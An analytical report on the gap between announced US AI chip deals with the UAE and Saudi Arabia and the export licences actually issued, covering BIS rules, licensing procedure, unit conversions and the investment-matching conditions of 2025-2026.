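# Announced AI chip deals and actual US export approvals: the cases of the UAE and Saudi Arabia

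## How an AI chip export is approved, and how to measure the gap

In May 2025 the United States announced partnerships with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia under which American companies would supply the two countries with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Exporting such chips to the Gulf required a licence from the US Commerce Department. The first licences under the partnerships came five to six months later and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the department authorised up to 35,000 each for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had founded that May. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had advertised 600,000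 over three years.

The gap between announced deals and approved exports has several possible explanations. Washington may have held licences back to extract investment, or because officials feared that China would gain the use of the chips. The licensing office may have lacked the staff to work faster. The companies may have announced more than they ever meant to buy, or ordered chips for buildings that had no power yet. The rules also changed. In July 2026 Commerce allowed named recipients in the UAE to receive AI chips without a licence for each export, and in November 2026 it restricted exports to data centres that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how licensing works and checking units carefully, because announced deals and licences are seldom measured in the same units.

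### What the chips are and why Washington controls them

Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules and issues licences, defines a controlled chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, lists the thresholds. The main category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its "performance density", the TPP divided by the area of the silicon, is at least 5.92. The density test stops designers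 from avoiding the rule by making smaller chips and selling more of them. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800. Servers that contain controlled chips also need a licence.

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so a rule that covered only goods shipped from the United States would miss much of the trade. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licence requirements to chips made abroad with American technology.

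The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed the controls in October 2022, on exports to China. It restated its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), saying that AI models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that the Chinese government wanted the chips in order to overtake the United States militarily. The Gulf matters because it could offer a way around the controls. A trader in a third country might resell chips to China, which export officials call diversion, or a Chinese company might rent or build servers outside China and train its models there.

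*The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a further difficulty. Customers can use AI chips over a network, so guarding a data centre does not show who benefits from the chips inside. Running American models on Gulf servers would also make it easier to steal their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The study, by four researchers who toured the UAE in late 2024, also gives an argument for selling, which is that Washington could attach conditions because no rival could supply chips, models and cloud services together at the same scale. G42 had by then reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese technology firms and removed equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from its data centres in order to secure Nvidia chips.

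### Country groups and the licence requirement of 2023

US export rules sort countries into lettered and numbered groups, and a country can belong to several. Group A contains close partners and members of arms-control arrangements. Countries in Group B qualify for several routine exemptions. Group D is for countries that raise a particular concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Until July 2026 the UAE belonged to B, D:3 and D:4, according to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the Federal Register notice in which BIS moved the country to the favoured group A:5. Saudi Arabia is in D:4.

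The UAE and Saudi Arabia came under the chip rule because they were already in country group D:4, an old listing about missiles. From 17 November 2023, BIS required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two favoured groups. (Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, so the requirement did not apply to it.) BIS had made no finding about the two Gulf states' AI companies. It said it used the broader list of countries because of the risk that chips would be diverted to China and Macau.

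In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security told reviewers to presume approval for exports to D:1 and D:4 countries outside the arms-embargoed group. They were to presume denial only if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Gulf company with no Chinese parent therefore needed a licence, but the default was to grant it. The presumption left reviewers free to attach conditions and set no deadline, but the wording of the rule alone cannot explain small or late licences. At least one application succeeded, as CSIS reported that in late 2024 the US government approved Nvidia H100 chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE.

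### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In its last week, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was a short list of close allies, and the bottom tier was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier and faced a national quota. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country over a set period, or about 50,000 high-end GPUs. A government could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances.

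Companies were to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, as President Trump began a tour of the Gulf, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Someone reading the news that week could easily have concluded that the Gulf was now free to buy chips.

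The announcement that the Diffusion Rule would not be enforced removed only what that rule had added, so in practice the worldwide licence requirement and the quotas fell away. The November 2023 requirement, which already covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia, stayed in force. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) also said that the non-enforcement policy changed none of the licence requirements that existed before 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in a July 2026 Federal Register notice, which said it was enforcing the chip requirement only for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies based in, or with a parent based in, D:5 countries or Macau. Six weeks earlier, after questions from exporters, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary in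 a third country still needed a licence.

The confusion arose because Commerce had set aside a published regulation by press release. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Lawyers at Pillsbury wrote afterwards that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance, with the Diffusion Rule still formally in effect. BIS ended the uncertainty only in November 2026, when it deleted most of the rule's text in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster described the result in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) as restoring the earlier requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5. The argument made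 no practical difference to a Gulf buyer in 2025, because large orders needed Washington's permission with or without the Diffusion Rule.

### From announcement to running chips

A president or a company can announce a chip sale, but the announcement does not authorize any exports. Neither does a framework agreement, which is a statement of intent signed by two governments, such as the one between the United States and the UAE in May 2025. Such an agreement can commit each side to security standards or investment, and it can show officials how their superiors want later applications decided. But an exporter who relied on it alone to ship a controlled chip would break the law.

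Next, the buyer signs a contract with the seller, which may be Nvidia, a server manufacturer or a cloud company. They can sign before they have a licence, and sellers normally make delivery conditional on getting one. The exporter then applies to BIS, stating the type, quantity and value of the goods, who will receive them, who will use them and for what.

Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application to BIS. BIS has nine days to refer an application to them, and they have thirty days to respond; a department that does not respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet level, and finally to the president. The order allows ninety days for the whole process, but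 the count pauses while BIS waits for answers from the applicant or assurances from the buyer's government, so months can pass without anyone missing a deadline. In Gulf cases, those assurances are much of what the US government wants.

The decision is also not always made through the formal sequence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the November 2026 rule, it stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Agencies seldom disclaim authorship of their own regulations. This was a rule, not a licence, but it is good evidence that other parts of the government can take over from BIS on AI chips.

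At the end of a review, BIS may approve the application, approve it with conditions, announce that it intends to deny it, or return it without action, in which case the exporter has to start again. An approval permits the export of stated goods, up to a stated quantity, to stated recipients, but does not require any shipment. Passing the chips on to someone else, even inside the same country, generally requires separate permission.

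The conditions on an approval can matter as much as the quantity of chips. Commerce made the November 2025 approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that Commerce should publish them so that later applicants would know what to build. A Federal Register rule on licences for chip sales to China gives some idea of what such terms look like. In it, BIS required that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay below half the volume sold to American customers, and that the recipient screen its own customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.

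The general rules did not cover remote use, so screening for it had to be written into licences. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export. Until November 2026, a data centre that had lawfully imported its chips could generally rent them to a Chinese customer unless its licence forbade it. The individual licence was therefore the main tool available to the officials who most feared Chinese access, which gave them a reason to take their time over each one.

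The last steps are shipping the chips and switching them on. The exporter reports the shipment to the US government electronically and, since the 2023 rule, prints the chip's control classification on the invoice. Switching the chips on requires a finished building with power, cooling and network connections but no further American approval, though the licence conditions still apply. Soliman complained that nobody had defined how long delivery should take after approval. He argued that delay reduces the chips' value because they are most valuable before the next generation arrives.

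### Comparing a promise with a licence

An export can be measured by the number of chips a licence authorises, the number that have arrived, or the number that are running. The government can track the first two, but outsiders mostly cannot, because the law forbids BIS to release information about individual licences unless it determines that disclosure is in the national interest. Public figures therefore come from official statements, company announcements and leaks, and the people behind them tend to choose the count that suits them.

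The November 2025 figure is a limit on purchases and does not show that the United States sent 35,000 chips to each country. Soliman wrote that each company could buy "up to 35,000" chips. Just Security's analysts reported that only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 before July 2026, and that Humain had received at least some chips in December 2025.

A second source of confusion is the time period. Humain's 600,000 chips over three years come to 200,000 a year. The licence for 35,000 covers about 6 percent of the total, or 17.5 percent of one year's share, and 35,000 is 35 percent of the 100,000 a year that G42 had sought. All these percentages are correct, but critics and defenders of the policy will choose different ones. BIS licences normally run for four years, and an exporter can apply for another at any point, so the number of chips in a licence is neither an annual rate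 nor a final total. The fairest comparison is between all the chips authorised by a given date and all those promised for delivery by then. If Humain had bought at an even pace from May 2025, it would have needed about 100,000 chips by November, and it had permission for roughly a third of them. This probably overstates the shortfall at that point, because building programmes start slowly and most of the chips would have come later.

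Chips also differ in computing power. Dividing the Diffusion Rule's quota of 790 million TPP by 50,000 GPUs gives 15,800 each, which is the score of an H100. The November licences were for the GB300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. 35,000 of those would exceed the same quota if each scored more than about 22,600, and each Blackwell GPU scores well above that. The licence for G42 therefore covered fewer chips but more computing power than the basic quota, which the Trump administration had thrown out as too restrictive.

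The hardest comparison is between chips and megawatts, because the largest Gulf announcements describe data centres by their electricity supply. Just Security's analysts estimated that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 350,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2.86 kilowatts per chip. Soliman, at the Middle East Institute, estimated roughly 500,000 per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts per chip. Neither explained the calculation, but Nvidia's hardware suggests a reason for the difference. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in a cabinet-sized system of 72 GPUs that draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 35,000 GPUs use 68 megawatts at the racks, which leaves 32 megawatts of a 100-megawatt supply for cooling, storage, wiring losses and some reserve. Half a million GPUs use about 970 megawatts at the racks, and the remaining 30 megawatts of a gigawatt supply could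 not cool such a site in the Gulf. The higher estimate therefore works only if the gigawatt means power delivered to the computers alone, or if it assumes an older chip that draws less. For a whole site filled with GB300s, 350,000 chips per gigawatt is the safer estimate.

The term "GB300" is used in two ways. In Nvidia's naming, it is a module that joins one Grace central processor to two Blackwell GPUs, and the 72-GPU cabinet holds 36 of these modules. The GPU on its own is the B300, but officials and journalists also use "GB300" loosely for a single GPU. If Commerce counted modules, each company received permission for 70,000 GPUs.

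| Meaning of "35,000 GB300s" | GPUs | Site power at 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt | Site power at 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU each | 35,000 | 100 MW | 70 MW |
| One module of two GPUs each | 70,000 | 200 MW | 140 MW |

The 100-megawatt figure fits the single-GPU reading, because 35,000 two-GPU modules would draw about 136 megawatts at the racks before any cooling. This is weak evidence of what Commerce meant, though, since whoever first converted the chips to megawatts may have assumed that a chip is a GPU. Counting modules instead of single GPUs doubles the size of the approval, so the wrong choice would put any percentage based on it off by a factor of two. Even 70,000 GPUs would be under an eighth of what Humain announced, and would fill at most a fifth of a one-gigawatt site.

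## The US–UAE agreement of May 2025 and the five months without licences

The best-known figure in the UAE deal, 500,000 AI chips a year, came from anonymous sources, and neither government announced it. On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the signing of an agreement in Abu Dhabi. The signatories were US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi state investment fund Mubadala, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. For almost five months after the signing, Lutnick's department, which issues export licences, granted none for Nvidia chips going to the UAE.

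### What the two governments announced

The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus, starting with 1 gigawatt, and American companies would operate the data centres. The department said the computing capacity was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon). The government agreement behind the campus was called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and Lutnick said it contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology". The release does not give the number of chips.

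A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), gives no number of chips either, but it lists two Emirati commitments. The UAE would pay for or build American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", and it would bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, with strong protections against diversion. According to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE, US agree on path for Abu Dhabi to buy advanced AI* (2025), Trump said on 16 May that the two countries had agreed to "create a path" for the UAE to buy advanced American chips. He called this "a very big contract", though "path" was more accurate.

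The UAE's state news agency, WAM, published its own version of the Commerce text. *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) lacks the sentence about security guarantees in Lutnick's statement and a passage about "stringent measures" against diversion. Lutnick's statement begins with "Today's agreement" in the American text and "The announcement of the campus" in the Emirati text.

The UAE appeared to accept the security terms, which its ambassador in Washington was soon promoting. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) said on 28 May that approved Emirati organisations would work within a "Regulated Technology Environment", with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. He did not say what an organisation had to do to win approval, and did not give a number of chips.

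### Where the 500,000 came from

Two days before the signing, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported for Bloomberg that a draft deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. A Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025) gave the same quantity, starting in 2025 and running at least through 2027, possibly until 2030. According to both accounts, a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42. The rest would go to American companies with data centres in the UAE, and Reuters named Microsoft and Oracle as candidates. Taken literally, these terms would have allowed 1.5 million chips over three years or 3 million over six.

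Both news agencies warned that the terms could still change. Reuters' sources said a working group that did not yet exist would define "advanced AI chip" and set the security requirements. So on the day of the ceremony, the negotiators had not yet agreed which chips the UAE could buy or how it would have to protect them.

The missing definition makes the reported numbers hard to interpret. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that G42 could buy the computing power of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. To match that estimate, each chip would have to equal 3.3 to 5 H100s if G42 bought 300,000 chips by 2027, or 1.7 to 2.5 H100s if it bought 600,000 by 2030. Reuters' sources said the chips might be from Nvidia's Blackwell generation or the more powerful Rubin generation due to follow, so the estimate could describe a shorter deal for newer chips or a longer deal for older ones.

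Bloomberg's sources also said the G42 total was about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the company. This implies an allowance of 250,000 to 375,000 H100s, far above the rule's basic quota of about 50,000 for a whole country. The sources must therefore have counted the larger quantities the rule offered to companies willing to make security commitments.

Electricity provides a rough check on whether the UAE could have used 500,000 chips a year. At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, each year's chips would need another 1.4 gigawatts. Al Otaiba said on 28 May that 200 megawatts were planned at the campus for 2026, enough for about 70,000 chips. Six years of imports at the full rate would need 8.6 gigawatts, more than the campus's planned total of 5 gigawatts. American companies had other sites in the UAE, and newer chips might have done more work per watt, but the gap is so large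 that 500,000 makes sense only as a ceiling. Bloomberg later wrote that Washington had planned to approve "up to" 500,000.

The Star's October 2025 story, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, also reports that before Trump's trip, the American plan had at one point been to approve up to about 100,000 chips a year. Negotiators then raised this to 500,000, so that G42's fifth alone equalled the earlier plan. Some US officials thought that Washington had received too little for the increase, particularly on China, and that the May agreement's security conditions were not detailed enough, so the deal had critics inside the government that had to issue the licences.

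### The $1.4 trillion pledge

The UAE had made its own offer two months before the signing. On 18 March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who chairs G42, met Trump in the Oval Office, on a visit partly meant to win easier access to Nvidia chips. Three days later, the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) announced a ten-year, $1.4 trillion "investment framework" covering AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the pledge helped the UAE's case for buying chips.

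The White House listed five projects alongside the total:

- The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and its partners BlackRock, Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners had brought Nvidia and xAI into a venture that hoped to raise up to $100 billion for data centres and energy.
- ADQ, a state fund that Tahnoon also chairs, planned a $25 billion energy and data-centre programme with the American firm Energy Capital Partners.
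- ADQ also had a $1.2 billion mining partnership with Orion Resource Partners.
- XRG, the international arm of the state oil company ADNOC, was investing in a gas export plant in Texas.
- Emirates Global Aluminium planned an American smelter, which the White House priced at $4 billion in May.

The four projects with prices add up to about $130 billion, or 9 percent of the pledge. Most of this is the $100 billion venture, which was to include other investors' money.

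Reuters' *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* (2025) reported that only the smelter on the list appeared to be a fully new deal, and the aluminium company said it had wanted to build one in the United States for several years. ADQ had announced its energy programme two days earlier. ADNOC had made the Texas investment public in 2024, when Biden was president. The White House did not explain how the UAE would reach $1.4 trillion, and in October Bloomberg reported that the UAE had still not divided the pledge into specific projects.

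The size of the promise also depends on how much the UAE had already invested. Spread evenly over ten years, $1.4 trillion is $140 billion a year, four times the White House's May fact sheet figure for all UAE direct investment in the United States in 2023, $35 billion. But Semafor reported in March 2025 that the UAE already had more than $1 trillion invested in the country. BIS used a similar figure in its July 2026 rule and called the whole sum "foreign direct investment" in a passage that The National (2026) quotes.

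The $35 billion and the $1 trillion cannot both measure direct investment, which in US statistics means owning at least 10 percent of a business. The $1 trillion presumably includes the smaller shareholdings and bonds that sovereign funds routinely buy. UAE Perspectives (2026), an Emirati government newsletter, calls the $1.4 trillion "additional" to the first trillion. If the UAE counts the new money the same way, routine purchases of American shares could fulfil part of the pledge.

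### Claims that the UAE is ahead of schedule

In June 2026 Lutnick and Al Mubarak met in Washington to review the first year. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) reports that they went over a progress report "showing the UAE significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets". The embassy published neither the targets nor the amount spent. In July the UAE's commercial attaché made the same claim and said the embassy had tracked more than 13 new deals worth over $10 billion since late February, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation, Pax Silica, and Expanding U.S.-U.A.E. Investment*. In October Al Otaiba put UAE spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the ambassador listed projects and prices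 without showing how they added up to that total.

The best public tally, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026), counts more than $100 billion of investments, purchases and other deals announced in the year after Trump's visit. That is less than the $140 billion that an even pace would require, and it measures announced deals rather than money spent.

The council, which promotes trade between the two countries, also included very different kinds of deals in its list. These include $65.5 billion of Boeing orders by Etihad, Emirates and Flydubai, American missile sales to the UAE, Microsoft's spending on data centres in the UAE and a $60 billion oil and gas programme there. The council did not say which entries it had added together, so the aircraft could make up more than half of the total or none of it. Semafor (2026) described the $1.4 trillion as covering "investments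 and procurement", whereas the White House had spoken only of investment. Buying aircraft supports American jobs but does not leave the UAE owning or financing anything in the United States.

The UAE could be ahead of its targets if its first-year target was low. Some of its plans schedule most of the spending for later years. The council reported an aim, which XRG supports, of expanding Emirati energy investment in the United States from $85 billion to about $440 billion by 2035. The increase would supply a quarter of the pledge. But nobody outside the two governments can check a claim about unpublished targets, and Lutnick's review was not an independent audit, since he and Al Mubarak were the two officials responsible for setting up the economic framework.

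### How matching worked

In the chip agreement, the UAE promised to match what it received with investment in the United States, a narrower commitment than the $1.4 trillion. Accounts of the terms differ. The White House compared the size and power of data centres in the two countries. Reuters' sources said that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built at home. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* describes the obligation as a dollar of American AI infrastructure for each dollar that the UAE spends on data centres in the region. By October, Bloomberg was reporting that the UAE would match the value of chip shipments dollar for dollar.

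These versions would cost the UAE very different amounts. An example is a purchase of 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, the H100 price given in Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips to company*. Newer chips cost more, but the comparison works the same way.

| Account | What the UAE owes in the United States | Obligation for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | About 286 MW of data centres, including their chips |
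| Malay Mail (Reuters) | A similar facility for each one G42 builds | The same, but only if G42 builds the site |
| Middle East AI News | A dollar of AI infrastructure for each dollar spent on data centres | $2.5 billion plus the cost of buildings, power and cooling |
| The Star (Bloomberg) | A dollar of investment for each dollar of chips | $2.5 billion |

The version that officials were applying by October was the cheapest, and the UAE could meet it in full while delivering only a small part of the $1.4 trillion it had pledged in March. At $25,000 a chip, the full 500,000 a year would cost $12.5 billion, so matching it for ten years would take $125 billion, or 9 percent of the pledge. At twice the price, it would take 18 percent.

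A US official told Bloomberg that Commerce gave its first approval after the UAE had made concrete plans for "a reciprocal amount of investment", so the UAE did not have to finish spending the money first. Bloomberg's sources said that later licences would depend partly on how the UAE's further investment plans developed, which would let Washington repeat the exchange with each batch of chips.

Reports disagree about the size of the first exchange. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, describes up to $1 billion of Emirati investment in return for permission to buy $1 billion of chips. That can only have been a first instalment, because $1 billion buys 40,000 chips at $25,000 each, which is 8 percent of one year's ceiling. Later in October, Bloomberg reported that Commerce had approved "several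 billion dollars worth" of chips. The official who spoke to Bloomberg would not give a value for the chips or the investment, so it is unclear whether the first exchange had grown or the two reports were counting different things.

The UAE did not object to matching in principle, but in 2025 it was disputed whether the investments had to come before the chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the arrangement a "two-way investment street" and quotes Brett McGurk praising Gulf states that "reinvest dollar for dollar" in the United States. McGurk, a former White House official, was advising Cisco, an American technology company that was a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus.

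### The delay from May to October

Opposition inside the US government was visible before the signing. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would break completely with China. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, demanded "verifiable guardrails". A Reuters source said on 15 May that resistance to the deal had grown over the previous day.

By mid-July officials were focusing on the chips that would go directly to G42. Middle East Eye, summarising another Wall Street Journal report, wrote that some officials wanted to end direct sales to the company and that Commerce did not plan to approve any chips for it. This objection did not apply to the 400,000 chips a year meant for American companies, which were to own and run their own equipment. But those companies had no licences either. Middle East Eye also cited a Bloomberg report from earlier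 in July that Commerce had not approved any chips for the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

Middle East Eye reported in May that National Security Council staff wanted to play down Trump's stop in the UAE, partly because of the country's links with China. Trump had dismissed many of them by July, but the licences still did not come. The UAE stayed polite in public, and on 23 July Al Otaiba (2025) said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan* that the country was "ready to fast track" the partnership.

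The dispute over investment became public in early October. investingLive summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the deal had stalled and that Lutnick was insisting the Emiratis finalise their American investments, which had not yet appeared, before he approved exports. Officials' worries about China also held up the deal. The delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had led the negotiations. Both had hoped to use the deal to show that exporting American AI would help the United States compete with China. Bloomberg reported that some Emirati officials were also frustrated with the slow approvals.

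According to Tom's Hardware, some people privately blamed Lutnick, but an Nvidia executive reportedly had no concerns about how the deal was going. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, said that Sacks and Lutnick were both "working diligently to get deals done". These statements carry little weight because they are what one would expect from a company awaiting a licence and a government denying a quarrel. The accounts of the Journal's reporting are second-hand, but the official cited by Bloomberg independently confirmed the main point, that approval followed the investment plans.

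Commerce issued the first licences in October, and none of the chips were for G42.

### Enforcing a promise or selling an approval

Lutnick had good reason to distrust the $1.4 trillion pledge, because most of it was not tied to specific projects and most of the projects it did include were old. Export licences were also the best way to get firmer commitments, since they were a top priority for the UAE, according to Bloomberg. Washington can stop a shipment that has not left, but it has much less control over chips already running in Abu Dhabi. Once the UAE had the chips, it could quietly abandon a ten-year investment plan. Exchanging small batches of chips for specific projects limits that risk. The timing supports this argument too, since the reports describe no finalised investments at the start of October but concrete plans by the time Commerce issued the licences.

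Matching can also serve security. Some officials and members of Congress objected to building such a large computing site outside the United States, in a country with close business ties to China. If the UAE had to build at least as much capacity in the United States, the agreement would not shift the balance of computing power away from America. This argument is compatible with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, because the act allows controls for foreign policy as well as national security.

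That defence is much stronger for the White House's version of matching than for the one Bloomberg described, because an American data centre of equal size keeps computing power in the United States. Under Bloomberg's version, the matching investment might go into an aluminium smelter or a gas pipeline. The accounts of the October exchange do not say which investments counted.

Critics of the condition can reply that investment in one country does not protect chips in another. If the reviewers thought the chips would be safe, waiting for investment delayed a sale that the administration considered good for the United States, and if they thought China might gain access, investment should not have changed their decision. The condition also gives the licensing department a financial reason to approve exports, which is a problem when other officials are raising security objections. Some officials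 already thought the May agreement was too vague about security, and Washington might have used its limited bargaining power with the UAE to demand stricter safeguards instead of investment.

Sacks argued for speed on the grounds that refusing American chips would push the Gulf towards Chinese suppliers. The evidence for this was thin in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering customers in the UAE a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, along with remote access to better systems in China, and had attracted little interest. Some Trump officials concluded that Huawei could not supply much. American companies were therefore unlikely to lose the market over a delay of a few months. This weakens one objection to Lutnick's approach, but it does not show that licensing decisions should have taken investment into account.

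The word "enforce" also implies that the UAE was late. The published commitment was to support American data centres as large as those in the UAE, and it had no deadline. The campus was not due to open its first 200 megawatts until 2026, so in the summer of 2025 it had no computing capacity for the UAE to match. Requiring firm investments before the first chip was exported was stricter than anything either government had announced. The signed terms may have required this, but the official summaries do not show that they did. Judging by the public text, Lutnick was adding a deadline to a vague commitment, which was reasonable, rather than enforcing a deadline the UAE had missed.

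Most likely, the investment condition held up the whole programme and security objections held up G42 for longer. American companies had to wait for Emirati investment plans, which distrust of G42 alone would not explain. The October licences included no chips for G42 even though the UAE had presented those plans, which suggests that investment was not the only obstacle. The evidence does not show how much of the five-month delay each obstacle caused, because the working group still had to settle the security requirements after the ceremony, and some of the delay would have occurred even if the UAE had presented its investments in May.

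## American cloud companies in the UAE: the first licences

On 8 October 2025, almost five months after the signing in Abu Dhabi, Bloomberg reported that Commerce had licensed Nvidia chips for the UAE, the first such licences since Trump took office. Reuters' *US approves some Nvidia UAE sales, Bloomberg News reports* (2025) put the value at several billion dollars. All the chips were for American companies with data centres in the UAE, according to the full Bloomberg article, which NDTV reprinted as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). G42 received no licence. Bloomberg's sources named the cloud company Oracle as one of the customers but declined to name the others.

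Nobody gave an exact value or number of chips, and some outlets reported misleading figures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* cited 500,000 Blackwell GPUs for the Gulf, but that was the reported annual ceiling for the whole UAE, not the quantity Commerce had licensed.

### Microsoft's figures

Microsoft gave the only detailed account of a licence. In a statement on 3 November, Microsoft (2025) said it was the first company to win UAE licences from the Trump administration, and that Commerce had approved them in September. The first approval therefore came 109 to 138 days after the signing, somewhat earlier than the October news suggested. Bloomberg called the licences it reported the administration's first for the UAE, so Microsoft was probably one of the unnamed customers.

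The September date weakens the case that Lutnick held back every licence until the UAE had firm investment plans, since the Wall Street Journal reported in early October that he was still waiting for them. Either the UAE had satisfied Lutnick before the Journal's sources knew, or Microsoft's applications went ahead anyway. Wccftech's *Forget China, NVIDIA AI Chips Are Now Going to the UAE* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attributing the approval to security work and saying that the company had "earned it". But Roach's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE* reports that Smith also thanked Lutnick personally for championing the licences.

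Microsoft had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. The September licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of GB300s.

A GB300 does the work of many A100s, which date from 2020, so the number of chips is much smaller than 60,400. TPP, the measure used in the export rules, allows a rough conversion. As Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), BIS calculates it from the chip's peak speed at each number length and takes the highest result. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16).

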